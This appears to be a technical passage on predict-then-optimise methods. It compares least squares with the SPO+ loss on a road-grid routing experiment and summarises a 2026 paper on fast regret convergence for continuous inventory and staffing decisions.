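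A method that relies only on the class of decision rules containing the best one cannot improve on the rate $n^{-(1+\kappa)/(2+\kappa)}$. Least squares does better because it also uses the form of the prediction model, but it loses this advantage when the model is wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid of roads with up to 1,000 observations, using the SPO+ loss in place of the sample cost. Least squares chose better routes than SPO+ when the model was correct. With a linear model that was too simple, SPO+ did better, though both methods still had substantial regret. With a flexible model, least squares again did better than SPO+ and came close to its own results with the correct model.

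Orders and staffing levels vary continuously, so there is no next-best decision to measure a margin against. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) instead measures how steeply the expected cost rises as the decision moves away from the best one, and limits how often it rises slowly. If the error in the estimated cost also changes smoothly with the decision, regret can fall faster than that error. The paper shows that many inventory and service problems meet these conditions.
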